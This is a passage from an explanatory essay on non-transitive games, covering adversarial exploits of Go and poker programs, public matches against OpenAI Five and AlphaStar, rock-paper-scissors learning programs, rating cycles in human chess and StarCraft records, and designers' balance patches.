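| KataGo, 2022 | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
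| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is high partly because the transformer itself had little training. Its adversary was also built from the original adversary, so the figure includes the original's training.

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show whether the newest networks are still exploitable. It would be surprising if these networks were immune, since every earlier fix had failed against a new adversary, but finding an attack may now take more computation. Shin's match doesn't show whether they are exploitable either, because Shin relied on ordinary play.

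### What this means for the spinning top

Wang and colleagues trained an agent to beat a very strong Go player on the full-sized board, which the spinning-top experiments had not done. They took the spinning-top hypothesis to imply that results involving programs as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and cited their cycle as evidence against this.

The transformer's training somewhat supports this view. As the program became stronger at ordinary Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. Over that range of skill, better play did not reduce the opportunity for a cycle.

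However, the hypothesis covers all possible policies, up to perfect play, and KataGo's losses show that it is far from perfect. The best programs may therefore still be in the wide part of the spinning top, below the narrow part.

Small boards partly test the hypothesis, because KataGo probably plays close to perfectly on them. The original adversary's attack works only on boards of at least 12 by 12. On 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, the later adversaries won some games through ordinary play and a favourable points adjustment, not through rings or gifts. The hypothesis would predict this, but a small board also leaves less room to build and surround a ring.

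Czarnecki and colleagues measured height by Nash clustering, whose results depend on which players are included. With only KataGo, an amateur and the adversary, all three belong to the same cluster, which puts the novice-level adversary on a par with KataGo. The result changes if we add Pelrine and a top professional, assuming that KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats Pelrine, Pelrine beats KataGo, and both people beat the amateur and the adversary. KataGo, Pelrine and the professional would then form the top cluster, and the adversary would drop below even the amateur, although it still beats KataGo. The hypothesis allows a low-ranked player to beat a top one in this way, but the three best players would still form a cycle.

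The Go results therefore don't refute the hypothesis, but defending it this way makes it less useful. If every successful exploit counts as proof that its target wasn't near the top, no experiment on an imperfect program can count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also gives no assurance about any program people can build today.

A more useful test is whether exploits become harder to find as programs improve. Crude exploits do become harder to find. Without search, an earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random near the edge of the board, while the 2022 network lost about 45% of its games as Black. With a few search visits per move, both networks became much harder to beat this way. Ring attacks show no such trend so far. Training a successful adversary took about 10% of KataGo's training computation in 2022 and 9% against the May 2024 network.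 The second figure includes training inherited from earlier adversaries, so an attack from scratch might take more.

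## Fixed policies against opponents who adapt

KataGo's network stayed fixed while its adversary trained against it. A program that changed after each defeat would have been harder to train against, so the cycle linking novices, KataGo and the adversary may depend on KataGo being frozen. Cycles connect policies, so a player who can switch policies isn't tied to one position in a cycle. How much switching helps depends on which side can adapt and how many games it gets.

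### Rock-paper-scissors between learners

A player who follows a fixed sequence of moves in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to an opponent who knows the sequence. A biased random player loses more slowly. If it plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.1 points a round, counting a win as 1 point and a loss as −1. The standard deviation of each round's result is about 0.8 points, so the opponent needs around 275 rounds before the average gain is two standard errors above zero. A bias half as large takes four times as many rounds to detect. The only fixed policy that an opponent can't exploit is to mix the three moves evenly and unpredictably.

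Two learners who adapt to each other can cycle through the same moves. Suppose each plays whatever would have beaten the other's last move, and the first round is rock against scissors. The players then win alternate rounds and are back at rock against scissors after six, with three wins each. If each responds to the other's whole record instead, they still cycle, repeating each move for longer and longer runs, but the frequency of each move approaches one third. Designers of equilibrium-finding software face the same problem. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods usually cycle or diverge, and proposes reducing an estimate of exploitability directly. Groups of people may cycle too, and *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) reviews this subject.

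A program that reacts to its opponent can still be exploited. COPYBOT, one of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues gathered, always plays the move that beats its opponent's last one. If the opponent plays rock, COPYBOT plays paper next, so the opponent should switch to scissors. COPYBOT then plays rock, and the opponent should play paper. An opponent who continues like this wins every round after the first. COPYBOT follows the same rule throughout, even as its moves change. Any learning program also has such a rule for choosing its moves, and over a long match that rule is a fixed policy.

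### OpenAI Five's 42 losses

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes. Over ten months, OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play a restricted version of the game. The program played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

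Two games could not show whether creative opponents might find a reliable weakness. OpenAI already knew of several weaknesses in an earlier bot built for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes an event where players tried to beat that bot by any means. In over 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit, one of which involved luring dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase. The professional Pajkatt beat one version of the bot partly by buying a healing item unusually early, a strategy the bot had never faced.

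OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Excluding those games, human teams won 42 of 4,117, or about 1%.

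Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once. One of them won ten games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota*. The other 28 shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the ten wins as a streak. The team kept split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack in several places at once instead of fighting as a group. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this one had very probably found a weakness it could reuse. OpenAI Five could not adapt because OpenAI had switched off its learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes.

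Most teams had little chance to do the same, since teams averaged 2.3 games each. The winners were also unusually good. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat the program, 63% of them in Immortal, the game's highest rank. The first team to win was a professional one from Thailand. Skill and some luck could therefore explain most of the single wins. The event is good evidence that weaknesses were hard to find in a couple of games, but it was too short to show how many teams could have learned the split-pushing strategy from a recording.

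### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind drew a different agent for each game from the league's equilibrium mixture, so what a player learned about one agent might not apply to the next. These agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a prototype that had to move the camera too, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game.

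By the sixth game, MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times, so adaptation may have helped. However, the prototype in that game had trained for seven days instead of 14 and also had to control the camera. On DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as the version without that restriction, but those ratings do not measure how well it plays against a person looking for weaknesses. A player with a 45% chance of winning each game would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty, so chance alone could explain MaNa's win in the sixth.

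The human side had very different opportunities to learn in these matches. The table adds ROA-Star's matches against three StarCraft professionals.

| Match | What the human side could study | Program's record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | Little during a two-game match | 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five against the public | One frozen version for four days | 7,215–42 |
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa | A changing set of agents | 10–0 |
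| AlphaStar's camera prototype against MaNa | Earlier games against other agents | 0–1 |
| ROA-Star against three professionals | Recordings, with a week to prepare | 32–28 |

The programs did better when people had less chance to prepare, but the programs also differed in strength. ROA-Star's falling win rate over the course of its matches is better evidence of adaptation, because the opponents were the same throughout.

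### Poker programs that lose more than a player who always folds

Poker programs are a harder test of the idea that a fixed policy must be exploitable, because their designers aim for an equilibrium. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the program Cepheus came so close to one in 2015 that the game is considered essentially solved. An opponent gains almost nothing by studying Cepheus. The no-limit game, where players may bet any number of their chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve the same way.

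The leading no-limit programs of 2016 solved a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how well this worked with a method called local best response. It plays against the program as follows:

1. It begins by treating all the two-card hands the program might hold as equally likely.
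2. After each action, it looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. It calculates the expected winnings from each available bet, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards, and chooses the best.

This attacker looks only one action ahead, so its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter would win. The highest bound found for each program is given here in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand:

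| Program | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| A player who folds every hand | 750 |

Against its worst opponent, each program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition, where the margin in each match among the top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head, although Act1 was less exploitable.

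Unlike the program's rivals in the competition, the attacker could look up its exact probabilities for every hand. An opponent at the table sees only the bets and, sometimes, the cards at the end. The figures measure how large the flaws were, but an ordinary opponent might need a very long match to find them.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, either. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Local best response lost 536 per hand when restricted to those actions, although a true best response would have won 90. Local best response won 2,403 per hand when it could choose from 56 bets.

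Later programs did much better. DeepStack, published in 2017, computed its strategy at each decision instead of relying on a stored solution, and local best response lost to it. In the same year, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, although they met in the evenings to compare notes on its weaknesses. Its strategy was not entirely fixed, because each night it computed better responses to bet sizes the professionals had been using. This brought its strategy closer to equilibrium without the greater risk of trying to learn the professionals' habits.

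### Training the worst opponent

Local best response depends on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general version that trains a neural network to estimate how good each position is against a particular target. Because the target's policy is fixed, its moves are part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards, so finding a best response becomes a learning problem for one player. Like the KataGo adversary, the exploiter predicts replies with the target's own policy. In games with hidden information, it also uses that policy to calculate what the target probably holds. The exploiter is only an approximate best response, so its winnings are again a lower bound on exploitability.

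On simple targets whose exploitability was known, the method usually recovered at least 95% of it. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand, well below the 4,020 from local best response. Lisý and Bowling got that higher figure with a version that could not bet until the third round. Such estimates depend heavily on the attack's setup.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs of the AlphaZero type, similar in design to KataGo. The stronger program won 77% of the games between them, but an exploiter won about 40% of its games against the stronger program and only 20% against the weaker one. They then trained exploiters in stages, starting with targets that barely searched and working up to full strength. The exploiters' win rate rose to around 90%, so the programs were probably far more exploitable than the first results suggested,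 and those results may not have ranked the two programs' exploitability correctly.

In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a rough approximation to equilibrium had 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the approximation. Researchers therefore also compare how long exploiters must train. For a program that will play people who cannot copy it, training time may matter more than final exploitability.

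A fixed policy's weaknesses can sometimes be found without training a full opponent. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for starting positions in a football video game where TiZero, a strong program, did much worse than a reference policy would have. The search altered positions that had already caused trouble and kept the one with the worst result for each area of the pitch. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

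### Tournaments where the opponents learn

Lanctot and colleagues also tested several learning methods against their 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, including regret matching, which gives more weight to moves that would have done better so far. One version kept a single tally of results, and two others kept a separate tally for each combination of recent moves.

| What the tallies depend on | Average score per match | Loss to worst opponent |
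|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 27 |
| Both players' last moves | 165 | 76 |
| Both players' last two moves | 175 | 149 |

Taking one earlier round into account more than tripled the average score. Adding a second raised it by only 11 points and nearly doubled the worst loss. Two rounds have 81 possible combinations, so in a match of a thousand rounds each tally is based on only about 12 rounds, and an opponent can exploit the resulting errors.

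Better design reduced this drawback. Another learner kept track of which suggestions, such as "play what beats the opponent's last move", were working. It averaged 165 points and lost only 16 to its worst opponent. A network that trained against both the 43 programs and a learning copy of itself averaged 258 points and lost 11, but it could not beat GREENBERG or IOCAINEBOT, the hand-written winners of the original competitions. A method that aimed only for equilibrium was hard to exploit but earned almost nothing from the others.

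A learner's skill against one group of opponents carries over only partly to another. A network trained against all 43 programs averaged 220 points a match. When it was trained against 33 of them and tested on the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130.

Rankings also depend on which programs compete. In *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) entered 54 programs of 18 types, most of them able to learn as they played, in 500-round matches. Three copies of a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next, took the top three places. When only 19 programs competed, a reinforcement learner won with 3,985 points, and the same type of recurrent network came second with 933. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical orders.

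Deng and colleagues counted 177 cycles of three among the 816 possible trios of the 18 types in the smaller field. Deciding every pairing by a coin toss would produce about 204. Only about ten of the cycles had a smallest winning margin above roughly 16 points per match. The average scores of two players choosing at random would typically differ by about six points over ten matches, so some of the weaker cycles may be noise. The change of winner between the two fields is more convincing evidence that no single ranking describes these programs.

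### What an exploiter needs

The successful attacks on strong programs had several advantages that an opponent in a single match usually lacks:

- The target stayed still, at least for long enough to make the search worthwhile.
- The attacker could play a great many games or practise on a copy. The Go adversaries had a copy of KataGo's network, and the poker attacks had the programs' exact probabilities. The public had four days with OpenAI Five, but thousands of teams were trying.
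- Failure was cheap. An adversary in training can lose any number of games, and a Dota team that loses can queue again. Someone probing a poker program for money pays for every wrong guess.

Practising on a copy of the program is especially useful because the losses don't count towards the exploiter's record. Suppose an exploiter loses n games while looking for a weakness, then wins m games before the weakness is fixed. If all these games count, the exploiter wins m/(n + m) of them. With n = 100 and m = 10, that is about 9%. An exploiter who searches in private wins all 10 of the games that count. If the program never changes, the exploiter can keep using the weakness indefinitely.

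### Whether learning between games would close the holes

An advanced system could learn from a loss and avoid losing the same way again. Retraining would probably have defeated the strategy of the Dota team that won ten games, but it works less well against an opponent who can keep searching for weaknesses. In Go, repairs stopped known attacks with little effort, but a new adversary beat each repaired version. League training finds many weaknesses in advance, but only those that its own exploiters discover.

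Learning also gives an opponent something new to exploit. FREQBOT2, another of the 43 programs, plays to beat its opponent's most frequent move. An opponent that has mostly played rock can expect paper and play scissors until scissors becomes its own most frequent move. FREQBOT2 then switches to rock, and the opponent switches to paper. In poker, a player might lose a few small pots on purpose to teach a learning opponent the wrong lesson, then profit from that lesson in a large pot.

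Some learning methods limit this damage. Regret-minimising algorithms such as regret matching are designed to do almost as well as the best single move would have done if repeated throughout the match. In rock-paper-scissors, the scores for always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to zero against any sequence of moves, so the best of the three never loses overall. A learner that does almost as well cannot lose much per round in a long match, even if its opponent knows the algorithm. The guarantee covers the average over many rounds, so it is little help in a contest that happens once.

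A program that learns slowly can do worse than one that plays at random. In the 54-program tournament, the last three programs used decision trees to predict the next move and rebuilt them every 50 rounds. The worst lost more than a third of a point per round, while random play breaks even on average. Their rules stayed fixed between updates, so the recurrent networks, which updated after every round, probably had time to learn and exploit them.

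Continued learning also makes a program harder to test. Developers can attack a frozen program and repair the weaknesses they find before anyone else plays it, but a program that keeps learning may pick up a new weakness after they have finished testing.

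## Rating records: when the lower-rated player keeps winning

Chess federations and online gaming sites have recorded millions of results from human players, who keep adapting. These records often include cycles, as well as players who keep losing to someone with a lower rating. Most of the famous cases involve so few games that luck could have produced them.

### Shirov, Kramnik and Kasparov

In 1998 Alexei Shirov and Vladimir Kramnik played a match in Cazorla, Spain, for the right to challenge Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated chess player. Shirov won 5½–3½, with two wins and seven draws. Shirov's title match fell through for lack of money, and in 2000 Kasparov played Kramnik in London instead. Kramnik won 8½–6½, with two wins and 13 draws. Kasparov won more than a dozen classical games against Shirov and never lost one.

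The lower-rated player won both matches. Kasparov was rated about 80 points above Kramnik, so the Elo formula predicted he would score about nine points in their 15 games. He scored six and a half. But each match had only two decisive games, and if the players were equal, the same player would win both half the time.

Kasparov's record against Shirov is much firmer, but it is also the only one that the ratings predict. Kasparov was usually more than 100 points ahead. If a lead of that size means winning four out of five decisive games, a run of twelve wins without a loss would still happen only 7% of the time, so Shirov's style may have suited Kasparov. But people remember this pairing because it was so lopsided, and a few such records should arise by chance among hundreds of pairs of grandmasters. Chance could also explain Ke Jie's record against Lee Sedol in Go, which stood at eight wins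 in ten games by the spring of 2016. A player with a 100-point lead would do at least that well about one time in four.

Three tennis players formed a circle over more matches. Rafael Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. The court surface explains much of this. Nadal won 14 of 16 matches against Federer on clay but only 10 of 24 elsewhere, while all of Davydenko's wins over Nadal came on hard courts. The circle would probably have broken if more of the matches had been on clay, because Nadal would have led Davydenko, or if fewer had been, because Federer would have led Nadal.

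Computer programs can play each other any number of times, which makes their cycles easier to check. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle among three versions of a Xiangqi (Chinese chess) program, saved one after another during self-play. The first version beat the second in 62% of games, and the second beat the third in 54%. The third evidently beat the first in 63%, though the paper misprints the winner's name. Elo ratings fitted to these figures would put the third version about 40 points above the second and make it a 56% favorite, but it lost to the second more often than it won.

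These games are good evidence that strength is not additive, but only weak evidence of a cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games, and in 100 games between equal programs, a given side wins 54 or more about a quarter of the time. The second and third versions may therefore be evenly matched, in which case there is no cycle. Even if they are, one of them scored 38% against the first version and the other 63%, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

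### How often luck makes a circle

Suppose three equal players each play the other two once, with no draws. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), so the chance of a cycle is 1/4. Ten players contain 120 sets of three, so ten equal players will produce 30 cycles on average, and the maximum possible is 40. Longer matches do not make cycles rarer if the players are equal, because one side nearly always finishes slightly ahead.

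Statisticians use the number of these circles to measure how badly a single ranking fits a set of results. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) deals with the more realistic case in which players differ in quality, as it notes they typically do. Luck still produces circles in that case. If A is 70 Elo points ahead of B, and B is 70 ahead of C, three single games form a circle 22% of the time, even if the Elo model is exactly right. With gaps of 200 points, the figure is about 10%. Whatever the gaps, the model makes both directions equally likely (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). A real cycle would keep going the same way round when the players met again.

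Telling a small advantage from luck takes many games. The standard error of a win rate over n games without draws is about 0.5/√n. An advantage of 5 percentage points equals two standard errors when n is 400. But a player with a true 55% chance will score below 55% about half the time, so a reliable test needs nearly twice as many games:

| True win rate | Games until the edge equals two standard errors | Games for an 80% chance of detecting it |
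|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 400 | 780 |
| 60% | 100 | 190 |
| 70% | 25 | 47 |

Showing that three players beat each other in a circle requires confirming all three results. If each player beats the next 55% of the time, an 80% chance of confirming all three requires about 1,170 games per pair, or 3,500 altogether. Draws reduce these numbers because they make scores less variable. If half the games are drawn, 200 games are enough to put a 55% score two standard errors above 50%. Very few pairs of human players play each other that many times.

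Short records can't establish that a game is transitive, either. The usual statistical tests assume transitivity and look for violations, so a small set of results will normally pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) proposes a test designed to confirm transitivity instead. Nearly even pairs of players are hard for any such test, because a tiny change could reverse which player is the favorite.

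### A billion games of chess and ten thousand of Xiangqi

The largest study of human play is *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, in which Sanjaya, Wang and Yang drew on more than a billion online games. Most came from Lichess, from which they sampled 120,000 games a month. Since few pairs of individuals had met often enough, they sorted players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a single strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of their games, with each color weighted equally. If two bands had no games in a given color combination, the researchers used the result that Elo predicts.

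Sanjaya and colleagues then counted the cycles of three that passed through each rating band, and measured cycling by Nash clustering. In every year they examined, both measures peaked at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700 and fell above and below that range, as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. Many players complain of getting stuck in this range. The researchers suggest that these players face more counter-strategies and must learn more ways to win before they can move up.

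I would expect a similar shape from the method even if chess had no cycles at all.

Neighbouring bands are almost equal in strength, so luck decides many of their results. A ten-point gap gives the stronger side a 51.4% chance, and confirming that edge would take nearly 5,000 games, assuming no draws. If the bands were ten points wide and ran from 1,000 to 2,500, a year's sample of 1.44 million games would give each pair of bands about 130 games on average, although similar players meet more often. At the extremes, where games are scarce, more of the table is filled with Elo's predictions, which can never form a cycle. Running the same procedure on simulated games that follow Elo exactly would show how much of the shape comes from the method.

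The link with players getting stuck is also doubtful. Online systems give newcomers a fixed starting rating, and one player's gain is roughly another's loss, so most people will have middling ratings whatever the game is like.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi from the site PlayOK. They also found larger clusters at middling ratings, and most of the cycles were among rating bands that beat 40% to 60% of the others. This evidence is much weaker because there were so few games. Even 50 bands would make 1,225 pairs, with an average of about eight games each.

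### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand and colleagues looked at individual players instead of rating bands, and concluded that real games are transitive but not additive. They used 4.7 million Lichess chess games in which one player was rated at least 2,400 and the other at least 2,200, and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games among 20,000 players. They kept only pairs who had met many times, then found the single disc game that best fit the results and checked whether it was transitive or cyclic.

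The best disc game was fully transitive for pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times. It was less transitive for StarCraft, even among pairs with more than 200 games. This fits the common view that chess is closer to a single scale. But the method describes only the largest pattern in the results, so it may miss smaller cycles. Requiring more games per pair also leaves fewer pairs, and so fewer loops that could contradict a ranking.

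The three studies are compatible, because a game can have many circles and still follow a ranking closely. Suppose 100 players are split into ten tiers of ten. Everyone beats everyone in a lower tier, and results within a tier are coin tosses. Each tier produces about 30 circles, for a total of about 300, all among players of similar strength. A ranking by tier still correctly predicts 4,500 of the 4,950 pairings. A study that counts circles would emphasize the 300, while one that looks for the main pattern would describe the game as transitive. Strength would not be additive either, since a top-tier player is as certain to beat someone in the second tier as someone in the bottom tier.

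Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, report that more than 70% of trios of StarCraft II players break transitivity in their best predictive model. They use a strong definition, under which a player must have a better chance against the lower-ranked of any two opponents. A player who beats a strong opponent 55% of the time and a weak one only 52% breaks this rule without any circle. In a large population, at most about a quarter of trios can be circles, so the 70% cannot all be circles.

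### Ratings that allow for counters

If part of a game is cyclic, a rating system that represents counters ought to predict results better. Multidimensional Elo does this by adding a position in a disc game to each player's rating. Lin, Shih and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games*, developed a method that is easier to read, called a neural counter table. It works as follows:

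1. A neural network gives each competitor an ordinary rating.
2. The method subtracts the rating's prediction from each actual result.
3. A second network sorts competitors into categories and learns a table of how much each category over- or underperforms against every other.
4. To predict a game, the method adds the table's correction to the rating's prediction.

Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, built a version that updates after every game without a neural network. Both versions were tested on the 45 civilisations in the strategy game Age of Empires II and on 91 decks in the card game Hearthstone. The competitors here are civilisations and decks, not people. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the stronger of two on games held back from training:

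| Method | Age of Empires II | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, update constant 16 | 52% | 75% |
| Elo, update constant 0.1 | 65% | 81% |
| Multidimensional Elo, constant 16 | 51% | 61% |
| Counter table updated after each game | 75% | 94% |
| Neural counter table | 75% | 95% |
| Separate prediction for every pair | 76% | 95% |

Counters clearly matter in both games, but their pattern is more complex than rock-paper-scissors. These counter tables had 81 categories, more than the number of civilisations. With only three categories, the neural version did no better than a plain rating. Multidimensional Elo's poor result may be due to its settings, since changing the update constant alone raised ordinary Elo's result by 12 points in Age of Empires.

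The advantage disappears when data are scarce. In League of Legends, where teams of five choose from 136 characters, almost every line-up in the data was different. The neural counter table identified the stronger line-up 91% of the time in its training games and 51% of the time in new ones.

In this respect, records of individual people resemble League of Legends more than Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues tested how well several rating systems predicted the next game, using a penalty that is 0.693 for a coin toss and lower for better predictions. On StarCraft, where players averaged 39 games each, Elo scored 0.571, multidimensional Elo 0.583, and a separate estimate for every pair of players 0.675, barely better than a coin toss. On Hearthstone, with 27 decks and about 4,600 games per deck, Elo scored 0.690 and multidimensional Elo 0.685. Both Hearthstone scores are only slightly better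 than a coin toss, but multidimensional Elo's improvement is about two and a half times as large as Elo's.

Lee and Chen reduce the problem by limiting how complicated the pattern of counters can be. They report that their model predicts results better than a one-number model where results are strongly intransitive, and about as well where a ranking mostly holds. A flexible model can therefore help even with human players, if it doesn't fit a counter to every upset.

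Other systems aim to rank competitors fairly rather than predict individual games. Nash averaging rates each competitor by its expected result against an equilibrium mixture of opponents or tasks. Unlike ratings based on average results, its ratings do not change when someone adds an exact copy of a competitor. Voting methods treat each task as a voter who ranks the competitors. One of them, Soft Condorcet Optimization, always ranks first any competitor that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks.

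Lanctot and colleagues compared these systems on results from 57 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the average error in finding and ordering the top three agents was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, 0.033 for Elo and 0.241 for Nash averaging. Nash averaging concentrates on the tasks where agents do worst, which may be unusual. The comparison somewhat favors voting, because the "correct" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the 57 separate rankings.

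### Who is missing from the records

Players have some choice over whom they face and how. In League of Legends, they choose characters partly to counter the other team. A chess professional can skip a tournament, and a player who keeps losing to one opponent has good reason to avoid that opponent. Gaming sites usually pair people with similar ratings, so strong players rarely face weak ones. Hamilton and colleagues note that pairing players by current rating may even prevent the ratings from settling.

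Players' styles also change. Shin Jin-seo lost most of a long run of early games against Park Jeong-hwan, then beat him 7–0 in a 2020 series. Their combined record looks fairly even, but it doesn't reflect either period. Measuring a small advantage takes many games, so the record often combines results from before and after the players changed.

The most important gap in these records is that hardly anyone trained purely to exploit one opponent. Players win tournaments by outscoring the whole field, so spending years learning to beat a single rival would be a poor use of time. A world championship match is the nearest exception. For his 2000 match against Kasparov, Kramnik prepared the Berlin Defence, a solid opening that was then unfashionable, and Kasparov never managed to beat it. But Kramnik was already one of the best players in the world and did not depend on that opening alone.

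The gap is easier to see in programs. Li and colleagues trained opponents to exploit the weaknesses of two Xiangqi programs. The exploiter won 25.5% of games against an ordinary self-play program but only 8.4% against JiangJun, which had trained against a mixture of its earlier versions. Results against ordinary opponents would not have measured this difference. Likewise, KataGo's record before 2022 did not show its weakness to ring attacks.

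## Games designed to be balanced, and what that does to the evidence

Much of the evidence for cycles comes from video games whose designers put counters in on purpose. Blizzard (StarCraft II, Hearthstone) and Riot Games (League of Legends) also change the rules when one option wins too often. Nobody adjusts chess or Go this way, but both have lasted because people enjoy them, and that may also affect how cyclic they look.

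### Counters between units

One StarCraft II triangle has a unit from each race. GamesRadar's *14 ways to win at StarCraft II* describes how Terran Marines, cheap infantry, can swarm the Protoss Immortal, an expensive armed walker. It also calls the Immortal an ideal counter to the Zerg Baneling, which bursts on contact and kills Marines.

Designers create such counters by setting numbers such as damage. Until 2020, a Baneling did 20 points of damage to most units and 35 to units Blizzard classes as "light". Light units are more common in a typical Terran infantry army than in a Protoss one.

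Blizzard tells players which units counter which. Blizzard Watch's *StarCraft 4.2.0 Patch Notes* mention a help section that lists what each unit is strong and weak against, and a Blizzard guide advises players to watch the enemy's units and mix in counters. Players who follow this advice can switch units, so a cycle among units doesn't necessarily produce one among players. A cycle among players is more likely when they must choose an army before they know what they will face, or can't rebuild it in time.

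### Patches and win rates

Soon after StarCraft II came out, Blizzard's *Developers Corner 1v1 Game Balance* (2010) gave North American win rates for each pair of races, adjusted for the players' skill. The figures are the first race's winning percentage:

| League, strongest first | Protoss v Terran | Protoss v Zerg | Terran v Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 49.6 | 52.8 | 49.6 |
| Platinum | 56.3 | 47.3 | 44.5 |
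| Gold | 61.0 | 61.1 | 49.5 |
| Silver | 63.6 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Bronze | 59.0 | 55.1 | 45.4 |

Blizzard planned changes that would mainly help Zerg, including a longer range for one of Zerg's main ground units, sturdier buildings, and delays to an early Terran attack. It justified them by citing players' complaints and its own staff's experience, and admitted that the win rates did not clearly support them in every league.

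The later figures come from different games, played by top players and collected on the website Team Liquid. Game Informer's *StarCraft II Factional Win Percentages Converging On 50 Percent* (2011) reports that Terran won 57% of its games in November 2010. By spring 2011, all three races' win rates were within one percentage point of 50%, and the most uneven pairing was Terran against Zerg, which Terran won 51.8% of the time. These figures can't isolate the effect of any one patch. Game Informer credits both Blizzard's changes and players who found answers to tactics that had seemed unbeatable.

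The races don't behave much like rock-paper-scissors. In four of the five leagues above they form a ranking, though not always the same one. Only Diamond has a circle, in which Terran beats Protoss, Protoss beats Zerg and Zerg beats Terran. Two of its three win rates are only 50.4%, and picking the winner of each matchup by coin toss would produce a circle one time in four. In the original StarCraft, *Data analysis on 8 million games* found a ranking at the highest level, with Terran ahead of both other races and Zerg ahead of Protoss.

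A race's win rate also depends on who plays it. In July 2012, Terran players in Korea won 51.2% of their games against Zerg, but GosuGamers' *Protoss on top according to TLPD stats* reports that without two players, TaeJa and Gumiho, the rate would have been 47.1%.

Designers often want to change one pairing without disturbing another. In 2020, Blizzard wanted to weaken Zerg against Protoss, but dropped its first plan for the Baneling because it would have hurt Zerg more against Terran. *Balance Update* (2020) instead cut the Baneling's basic damage from 20 to 18 and raised its bonus against light units from 15 to 17. Light units still took 35 points of damage, while many others could survive one more hit.

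Under the rules in Riot Games' *Life of a Patch*, designers weakened a League of Legends character that won more than 54.5% of games among average players. The limit fell as low as 52.5% for characters that players often banned before a match. Characters with a win rate below 49% became candidates for strengthening. *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs* found that characters' win rates cluster around 50%, with fewer extremes than expected, probably because of patches.

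Even experienced designers can misjudge a change. Blizzard's 2026 overhaul of StarCraft II changed dozens of values, including the number of workers each player starts with, which fell from 12 to 8 (*StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*). By July, Blizzard was strengthening Terran and Protoss to help them against Zerg (PCGamesN, *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta*, 2026). In October, it was testing a patch that reversed most of the overhaul's balance changes (Kicevski, *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*, 2026).

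### Why designers avoid a dominant strategy

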